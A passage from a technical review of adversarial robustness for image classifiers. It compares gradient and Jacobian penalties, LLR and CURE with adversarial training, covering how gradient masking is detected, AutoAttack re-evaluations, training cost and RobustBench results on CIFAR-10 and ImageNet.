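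### Proof everywhere or flexibility near the data

A global Lipschitz constant is a maximum, so one steep region anywhere reduces the certificate of every image, even if no image lies near it. The network therefore can't become steeper where two classes come close together. According to *LiST*, this rigidity often prevents networks from producing the large margins that certification needs.

A gradient or Jacobian penalty is averaged over training images, so the network can still be steep elsewhere. It also works with almost any architecture. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, and according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no known transformer has certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The gradient penalty of 2024, by contrast, worked well on Swin-B, which kept 77.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet,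 about 21 points more than the best LipNeXt. Differences in architecture and training may explain part of this gap, but the constraint probably explains a large part of it.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the penalty gives no certificate, even if it also covers random points near the training images. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises a network when it stretches the distance between random neighbouring points by more than a chosen factor L. The penalty never reached zero for the stricter values of L, and even a zero on the sampled pairs would not bound the stretch in the worst direction, so the paper treats its robustness results as purely empirical. Enforcing the limit more strictly, by raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100, also reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST, 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 46 points on Imagenette, a ten-class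 subset of ImageNet.

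## Small gradients without robustness, and how to test for it

Most sensitivity penalties provide no certificate, so the evidence that they work is that attacks fail. But most attacks follow the input gradient, which a gradient penalty shrinks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that small gradients can hinder these attacks while the network remains vulnerable to small perturbations. A penalty can become small without making the network robust if the loss saturates, if the loss is flat only at the image itself, or if the loss gradient is small only on training images.

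### A saturated loss

In the logistic model from earlier sections, the image with margin 2 has an input gradient 0.12 times as long as the weight vector w. Multiplying the weights and the constant b by 10 raises the margin to 20 and lowers the probability of the wrong class to 2 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient's length is this probability times the length of the new weight vector, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times the length of the original w. The smallest successful attack is still 0.2, as it was when the weights were doubled. Dividing the loss gap by the gradient norm, as Finlay and colleagues suggested, would give an estimated distance to the nearest error of more than three million units.

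For a correctly classified image like this one, larger weights reduce both the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty, so neither term discourages saturation. Some other penalties discourage it because they increase. The squared norm of the logit Jacobian becomes 100 times larger. The linearisation error that LLR penalises also grows, from 0.83 to 10 at a budget of 0.3, because it includes the steep part of the loss beyond the decision boundary.

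A tiny gradient doesn't necessarily stop an attack. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the derivatives, which don't change when the gradient is rescaled. These attacks can fail when the computer rounds the derivatives to zero. In the usual single precision, a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1, so a program that subtracts this probability from 1 gets a gradient of exactly zero.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network that used a different kind of defence. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%. PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 78.9%, but PGD on the difference between two class scores reduced it to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, also made the cross-entropy attack much more effective. SOAR's very confident networks had the same weakness.

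### Flat at the image, steep nearby

Suppose that raising one pixel value by t changes the margin of a ReLU network to

m(t) = 2 − 500 · ReLU(t − 0.01)

The slope at the image is zero, so a gradient or Jacobian penalty has nothing to reduce. A finite difference with a step of 0.01 also measures no change, because the slope begins only at the end of that step. Yet the prediction changes at t = 0.014, which is less than half the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

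FGSM fails here because it steps along the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so the image doesn't change. PGD with a random start lands on the slope in 34% of attempts and then succeeds. With 20 restarts each, only about one run in 4,000 would miss the error. The odds could be much worse for an image with thousands of pixel values, where the steep region may occupy a tiny part of the allowed volume.

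Qin and colleagues plotted the loss around a CIFAR-10 image for networks trained with one or two PGD steps, which had 0% robust accuracy. The surfaces were jagged, and the perturbation an attack found for the two-step network looked like random noise, which they describe as a common sign of masking. LLR with two search steps gave a smooth surface, and its linearisation errors on test images were similar to those after 20-step adversarial training.

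### Small gradients on training images only

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked gradient norms while training networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. After about 50 epochs, the average norm kept falling on training images but rose on test images. They suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialisation.

Saturation probably explains part of the gap. In the logistic model, multiplying the weights by 10 nearly eliminates the gradient for an image with margin 2. For a misclassified image with margin −2, it makes the gradient 11 times larger, because the probability of the wrong class is already close to 1 and the gradient grows roughly in proportion to the weights. A network classifies almost all its training images correctly but not all its test images, so growing weights can shrink the average gradient on the training set while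 increasing it on the test set.

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The error rate on test images kept falling throughout training, but after 40 to 50 epochs the test cross-entropy, the gradient norm and the vulnerability to attack all began to rise. Stopping at the lowest test loss gave a much less vulnerable network, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy.

These networks had either no regularisation or PGD training of varying strength, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about gradient penalties. But a penalty also acts only on training images, so its value there could be just as misleading. This failure is easy to detect, because the gradients on test images are large and an ordinary attack can follow them.

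### Three conditions at once

Finlay and Oberman derived a bound that shows what a small gradient leaves out. They use a loss equal to the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class, so an image is misclassified once the loss exceeds ℓ₀ = 0. No perturbation shorter than ε can cause an error if

(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_* ≥ ε

Here ω(ε) is the most by which the loss can exceed its first-order prediction, over all images and all perturbations of size up to ε. The proof starts with the loss at the image and adds the largest first-order increase, ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*, and the largest error, ω(ε). If the total is no higher than ℓ₀, no perturbation shorter than ε can push the loss past the threshold.

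The bound therefore requires a large gap between the loss and the threshold, a small gradient and a small linearisation error. It also works with the cross-entropy and with the error measured around a single image. In the two-pixel network, the gap is 0.405 and the gradient norm is 3. At ε = 0.05, the linearisation error is 0.037 and the left-hand side is 0.123, which is above ε, so the prediction is safe. At ε = 0.1, the error is 0.157 and the left-hand side is 0.083, which is below ε, so the bound does not guarantee safety, and an attack of that size succeeds.

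The saturated logistic model looks robust if we consider only its gap of 0.693 and its near-zero gradient, but its linearisation error at ε = 0.2 is also 0.693, as large as the whole gap. In the ReLU example above, too, the entire rise in the loss is linearisation error.

Finlay and Oberman apply the same reasoning to the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. A very high temperature shrinks the gradients but also makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the gap closes. A temperature near zero gives a large gap but makes the loss extremely steep at the decision boundary. Neither extreme makes the network more robust.

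The bound cannot be used to certify a deep network because nobody can compute ω exactly. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling images and perturbations and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest errors. For their CIFAR-10 network with the stronger squared ℓ1 penalty, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but their attacks caused errors on 58.7% of images. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some images because ω is hard to estimate.

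### Telling masking from robustness

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without certificates from the 2018 ICLR conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for defences whose design makes gradient masking inevitable, for example through randomness or operations without a derivative. PGD adversarial training was one of the two that did not. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

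Sensitivity penalties aren't designed to mask gradients, but training can still produce masking. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the loss under a particular attack is only a stand-in for the true worst-case loss, and training may lower the first without lowering the second. They used gradient-free attacks to cut the accuracy of several defences to nearly zero.

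Mistakes of this kind were common. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences. They largely blame the difficulty of evaluating security. The table lists the main checks, including the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues identified.

| Check | Result that suggests masking or a weak attack |
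| --- | --- |
| More steps and random restarts | Accuracy keeps falling |
| One step against many | FGSM causes more errors than PGD |
| A loss based on score differences | Accuracy is much lower than with cross-entropy |
| A gradient-free attack, or 100,000 random samples | It finds errors that PGD misses |
| Examples made against another network | They cause more errors than the network's own gradients do |
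| A larger budget | Accuracy stops falling before it reaches zero, or rises |

Adding steps is the simplest check, but it can be misleading. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size stops making progress after a few iterations, so a thousand iterations may be little better than a hundred. The best step size also varies between networks. On one adversarially trained network, PGD with steps of one tenth of the perturbation budget left 61.4% accuracy, while steps of twice the budget left 38.2%. On most networks, such large steps made the attack weaker. Croce and Hein suggest that the exceptions have loss surfaces unsuited to ordinary gradient steps, and that huge steps work better there because they act as a kind of informed random search.

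APGD, a version of PGD, starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget. At set points, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point found so far.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with the cross-entropy and once with a loss that saturation can't affect:

−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

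Multiplying all the logits by 10 scales the numerator and denominator of the score-based loss equally, so the loss stays the same. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy when APGD used the cross-entropy and 0% when it used a targeted version of this loss. Across the 49 deterministic networks in the study, APGD was never more than 12 points behind the best attack with the targeted loss, but up to 89 points behind with the cross-entropy.

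Gradient-free attacks matter most when gradients carry almost no information. One defence in the study, with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, replaced ReLU with an activation that makes the network's output discontinuous. The FAB attack, which uses gradients, caused no errors beyond those on clean images, while the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%. A longer run on 500 images reduced it to 8.0%.

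Gradient-free attacks can expose severe gradient masking, but they are weaker than PGD on most networks, so they are a poor measure of robustness.

Transfer attacks revealed gradient masking in Ross and Doshi-Velez's distilled networks, and testing at larger budgets showed that an attack used by Hoffman and colleagues was weak. The penalised ImageNet network of 2024 passed both checks.

### CURE and LLR under AutoAttack

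Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran several of these checks on CURE. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 or 100 lowered their WideResNet's accuracy by only 0.3 points, to 41.1%. Under SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes from differences between loss values, accuracy was 44.5%. They also compared how far SPSA and 100-step PGD could lower the margin on each of 1,000 images. The two attacks performed similarly on most images, and SPSA did clearly better on only a few.

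These checks are good evidence against severe masking, but they don't show that 41.1% was the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the CURE networks, which they obtained from the researchers, and on the published LLR network. All figures in the table are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The AutoAttack column counts an image as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score differences | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
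| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4% | 41.7% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 36.7% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| LLR, WideResNet | 52.8% | 55.7% | 52.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

CURE loses 2.9 points on the larger network and 2.6 on the smaller one, while adversarial training loses 3.0. CURE's original figures were therefore too high, but no more so than adversarial training's. Nearly all of CURE's drop comes from the choice of loss, since APGD with cross-entropy almost exactly reproduces the published accuracies. The Square Attack is by far the weakest on every network, as expected if gradients are not severely masked.

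LLR was the only one of the 49 deterministic networks for which AutoAttack did not find an accuracy below the published one; AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. Qin and colleagues had tested LLR unusually thoroughly, with up to 36,000 attack steps per image. AutoAttack reached nearly the same result with about 1,900 gradient steps and at most 5,000 queries.

However, the re-evaluation doesn't show that LLR clearly outperformed the best adversarial training of the time. A published TRADES network had 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a nearly identical perturbation budget of 0.031. LLR's advantage of almost nine points over Mądry and colleagues' network is also not a fair measure of the penalty's effect, because the networks differ in architecture, activation function and training schedule.

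### A Jacobian defence that collapsed

Another defence in Croce and Hein's study did much worse. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020) trains a network so that its input gradients resemble natural images, using a second network trained to tell the two apart. This constrains the gradient's appearance more than its size. The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 15.5%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0.3%. Croce and Hein had to retrain this network from the published code, so it may have differed somewhat from the original.

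The original attack was probably too weak. Masking doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because the network's gradients were useful enough for PGD with 100 steps and five restarts to reduce accuracy to 1.9%. FAB left 58.1% accuracy and the Square Attack left 71.4%, so anyone who had tested with the Square Attack alone would have thought the network very robust. The result also fits the edge-alignment experiments of 2024, in which one network was not robust even though its gradients traced the edges of objects.

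### What a passed test is worth

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their five warning signs might not cover every case of masking, but researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs are not a conclusive test. They studied defences that add random noise to the network, but the logic applies equally to sensitivity penalties. For example, if a gradient-free attack does worse than PGD, both attacks may simply be weak.

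*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) introduced the binarization test, which checks the attack used in an evaluation. For a given clean image, the test uses the original network's features to build a two-class classifier for which an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the budget. The evaluator then runs the same attack on this classifier as in the original evaluation. If the attack can't find an adversarial example, it is too weak, and its failure on the original network is only weak evidence of robustness. The test would be especially useful for penalised networks, for which a failed attack could reflect either robustness or an uninformative gradient.

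AutoAttack is still the standard robustness test. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of models tested with AutoAttack, as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, calls reliance on a fixed set of attacks the field's most consequential untested assumption, since new attacks routinely defeat defences that passed earlier ones. The 2020 AutoAttack results for CURE and LLR are only upper limits on their robust accuracy. A stronger attack could lower them, though probably not by much for LLR, which had already withstood a far longer search.

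## Robust accuracy and computing cost against adversarial training

To be a good substitute for adversarial training, a sensitivity penalty must produce models that withstand strong attacks and must also take less computation to train with. Single-step adversarial training is harder to beat on computation than multi-step PGD training, the baseline in most early papers.

### Counting passes through the network

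Researchers time their training on different hardware, so the number of forward and backward passes per weight update is a better measure for comparing methods. Ordinary training takes two passes, one of each. Each PGD step adds two more, so adversarial training with k PGD steps takes 2k + 2 passes, which is 8 for three steps, 16 for seven and 22 for ten. Single-step adversarial training takes 4.

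*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* counts five passes for the gradient penalty, of which four are for double backpropagation and the fifth is probably a separate backward pass for the ordinary loss. A Jacobian penalty with one random projection also takes about five, since the only change is that it uses the gradient of a random combination of scores instead of the gradient of the loss.

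CURE computes input gradients at two points and differentiates through both, which takes about eight passes. LLR with k search steps takes about 2k + 6 passes: two for the clean loss and its gradient, 2k for the search, two for the loss at the point the search finds, and two to differentiate the gradient term.

The table compares these estimates with measured times, both relative to ordinary training. The measured times come from Finlay and Oberman, and from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Shafahi, Hoffman, Srinivas and their respective colleagues.

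| Training | Passes per update | Relative passes | Relative time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-step adversarial | 4 | 2 | – |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Jacobian penalty, one projection | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 2 |
| CURE | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| PGD-3 | 8 | 4 | 3.9 to 5 |
| LLR, two search steps | 10 | 5 | – |
| PGD-7 | 16 | 8 | 5.9 to 6.4 |

The estimates are good for the 2024 ImageNet transformer, where each pass took about 0.37 seconds with ordinary training, the gradient penalty and PGD-3. The estimate for PGD-7 is too high, probably because an attack step doesn't need derivatives with respect to the weights. If a program skips them, an attack step takes roughly two thirds as long as a weight update, and PGD-7 takes 5.7 times as long as ordinary training.

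The number of passes also explains most of LLR's speed advantage on ImageNet. LLR with two search steps takes about 10 passes, while the 30-step adversarial training that Qin and colleagues compared it with takes 62, a ratio of 6.2 against a measured speed-up of 5.1. LLR would have no speed advantage over PGD-3. On CIFAR-10, LLR uses ten search steps and takes about 26 passes, well above PGD-7.

Training time also depends on the number of updates, which can matter more than the number of passes per update. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cut training from 300 epochs to 100, or from about three weeks to one on eight GPUs, by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. Replacing PGD-3 with the penalty saves only 37% of the time, and adversarial training can start from the same network too.

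The penalty takes 37% less training time than adversarial training, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 is 4.5 points lower. No published comparison seems to give the two methods equal time, which would mean stopping adversarial training after 63 epochs and running the penalty for 100. Such a comparison would be useful because it would show how much accuracy adversarial training loses by stopping early.

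### Memory and tuning

PGD can discard the activations from one attack step before it starts the next, so extra steps take time but hardly any memory. Double backpropagation has to keep the first backward pass in memory. The *FastAT Benchmark* reimplements more than twenty methods in one codebase, including GradAlign, which uses double backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign's peak memory was 2.0 GB, compared with 1.4 GB for both plain single-step and multi-step adversarial training.

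Computing second derivatives can also take longer than the number of passes suggests. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 2.9 times as long as N-FGSM, the single-step method with stronger noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images, it took 4.4 times as long as N-FGSM and was slower than multi-step PGD training.

Tuning can use up all the computation that a gradient penalty saves. Two training runs with the penalty take a combined ten passes per update, more than one run of PGD-3, so a single extra trial to find a good penalty weight makes the penalty slower. Adversarial training also needs tuning, but its main setting, the budget ε, comes directly from the attack the model should resist. The first-order argument gives a penalty weight for each ε, but the best weight in practice has often been different.

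Single-step adversarial training also requires tuning effort that is easy to overlook. Teymourian and colleagues searched for settings that would make earlier single-step methods robust on the medical images of PathMNIST. They found none for some methods, and the settings that worked for others did much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### Free and single-step adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training, from 2019, removes the separate attack passes. A backward pass that computes derivatives for the weights can also compute them for the pixels with almost no extra computation. Free training uses both to update the weights and the perturbation in the same step. One step makes a weak attack, so the method repeats each batch several times, carries the perturbation over, and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor. Each update takes one forward and one backward pass,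 as in ordinary training.

Wong and colleagues' single-step training with a random start takes four passes, and several later methods improve on it. The *FastAT Benchmark* trained a ResNet-18 with each method on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, without extra data, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
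| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| FGSM with ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from information saved during earlier ones, comes within a percentage point of the best PGD result and takes 38% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet it again nearly matches PGD, but storing this information raises peak memory from 4.6 GB to 18.6 GB.

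The benchmark's conclusion that single-step methods can surpass PGD training holds on CIFAR-10 only against PGD without weight averaging. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the final network. The paper says that every method used it, but lists PGD with averaging as a separate entry that is six points more robust. The plain PGD entry therefore seems to lack a technique that the other methods had.

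Single-step training is also less reliable. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across the three runs was 5 points for FGSM with a random start and 25 points for ELLE. ELLE's figures are consistent with two runs at around 47% and one that collapsed. A user may need several runs to get a good network and should check each network with a multi-step attack.

### What penalties still save

On CIFAR-10, penalties that replace adversarial examples save no computation compared with fast adversarial training. Wong and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 is listed on *RobustBench* with 83.3% clean accuracy and 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The same architecture trained with the 2024 ℓ1 gradient penalty reached 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack, and needed five passes per update instead of four. CURE's ResNet-18 reached 33.7% under AutoAttack.

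The case for the penalty is stronger on ImageNet. The penalised ResNet-50 with SiLU activations has 61.8% clean accuracy and 30.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 55.6% and 26.2% for Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50. The two networks differ in activation function and training schedule, so this doesn't prove the penalty is better than the single-step attack. But on Swin-B, with the same activation function and training schedule, single-step training with a random start led to catastrophic overfitting and the penalty didn't. That comparison left out newer single-step methods such as N-FGSM, which might have stayed stable.

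So the penalty's remaining advantage over single-step training is mainly stability, not speed. Against PGD-3 it does save time, but for somewhat less robustness.

### The penalties' results side by side

The next table lists robust accuracies for the main penalties, each with the closest adversarially trained network. Perturbation budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm unless marked ℓ2. The Swin-L figures come from *RobustBench*.

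| Penalty | Dataset and budget | Network | Attack | Penalty's accuracy | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared ℓ1 gradient, Finlay and Oberman | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNeXt-34 | Best of four attacks | 41.3% | 54.0% (PGD-7) |
| ℓ1 gradient, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 39.6% | 42.1% (PGD-3) |
| Jacobian, Noack and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide ResNet | PGD-40 | 11.2% | 38.4% (PGD-7, ℓ2) |
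| SOAR, Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small ResNet | Targeted PGD | 18.3% | 39.0% (PGD-10) |
| CURE, Qin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide-ResNet-28-8 | PGD on every wrong class | 45.4% | 48.8% |
| LLR, Qin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide-ResNet-28-8 | PGD on every wrong class | 51.1% | 48.8% |
| Gradient and low-curvature layers, Srinivas and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 0.2 | ResNet-18 | PGD | 42.7% | 45.0% (PGD-3) |
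| LLR, Qin and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-152 | Untargeted PGD | 47.0% | 39.7% (PGD-30) |
| ℓ1 gradient, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, SiLU | AutoAttack | 30.6% | 33.4% (PGD-3) |
| ℓ1 gradient, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-B | AutoAttack | 51.6% | 56.1% (PGD-3) |
| ℓ1 gradient, *RobustBench* | ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | AutoAttack | 53.8% | 59.6% |

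The safest comparison is between the two accuracies in one row, where the network and the attack are the same. The CURE row and the first LLR row differ only in the penalty, so LLR's lead of almost six points is also meaningful. Most other differences between rows can't be attributed to the penalty alone. For example, the table doesn't show whether SOAR is better than the Jacobian penalty, because the two were tested with different attacks and networks.

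Even comparisons within a row may use a weak baseline. The baselines for PreActResNet-18 and the Jacobian penalty were trained with a different budget or norm from the one used in the test, which makes the penalty look better than it should. A weak baseline probably also explains part of LLR's seven-point lead on ImageNet. By 2024, adversarial training with PGD-3 reached 56.1% robust accuracy on a Swin-B with about an eighth as many passes per update as the PGD-30 baseline, though part of the increase over that baseline comes from the newer architecture and training recipe.

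Adversarial training has higher robust accuracy in every row except the two for LLR, by 2 to 27 points. LLR is the only penalty in the table that runs a multi-step search for a bad perturbation at each update. The penalties without such a search haven't matched a multi-step baseline at these budgets.

### Where adversarial training stands in 2025 and 2026

The best CIFAR-10 model in *RobustBench*'s Model Zoo, its collection of downloadable models, has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best ImageNet model has 78.6% clean accuracy and 59.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024 and still seems to be current, since *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 ranking, none from after 2024. Better models may exist outside that ranking.

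Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 comes from larger networks and from generated training images, which diffusion models can supply in almost any number. A few entries in the Model Zoo show roughly how much these two changes help.

| Network | Extra training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 2020 | 57.1% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million generated | 2021 | 58.5% |
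| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million generated | 2021 | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 2021 | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Generated by a better model | 2023 | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Generated | 2024 | 73.7% |

WideResNet-70-16 has 9 points higher robust accuracy when trained with generated images, and another 4.6 points with better generated images. When both are trained on the same images, it scores 7.6 points higher than an 18-layer network. An 18-layer network trained with generated images is slightly more robust than the far larger WideResNet-70-16 trained without them. Other parts of the training recipe also changed between papers, so these differences are not due to data or network size alone. The *FastAT Benchmark* paper warns that generated images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the results.

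None of the 75 robust CIFAR-10 models in the Model Zoo gets its robustness from a sensitivity penalty alone. LLR's 52.8% under AutoAttack would put it in about 65th place, and CURE's 38.5% would put it last. LLR used a smaller network and no generated images, so these results don't show that penalties are 20 points worse than adversarial training. Nobody seems to have trained a network with a sensitivity penalty on 100 million generated images. At that scale, using 5 passes per update instead of 22 would save a lot of computation.

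The comparison is fairer on ImageNet, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same architectures as the leading adversarially trained models. Their Swin-L and Swin-B, trained only with the ℓ1 gradient penalty, rank 13th and 15th among the 29 robust models in the Model Zoo.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B | ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
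| Swin-B | Adversarial, 2023 recipe | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial, 2022 recipe | 74.7% | 38.3% |
| Swin-L | ℓ1 gradient penalty | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial, 2023 recipe | 78.9% | 59.6% |

The larger network adds 2.3 points with the penalty and 3.4 with adversarial training, so scale has not closed the gap. The gap may have grown, but a one-point difference could be chance with the 5,000 test images that *RobustBench* uses for ImageNet. The two adversarial recipes for Swin-B are 18 points apart, about four times the gap between the penalty and the better recipe. A modern recipe therefore matters more here than the choice between the penalty and adversarial examples, and some of the penalties' poor results from 2018 to 2020 may be due as much to the recipes of the time as to the penalties themselves.

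*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retests the penalised Swin-B on 1,000 ImageNet images. The model's accuracy was 55.6% under 100-step PGD and 53.1% under AutoAttack. This 2.5-point drop is similar to that of most adversarially trained models in the same test, which is further evidence against gradient masking. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S reached 53.6% under AutoAttack with 50 million parameters, compared with 88 million for the penalised Swin-B.
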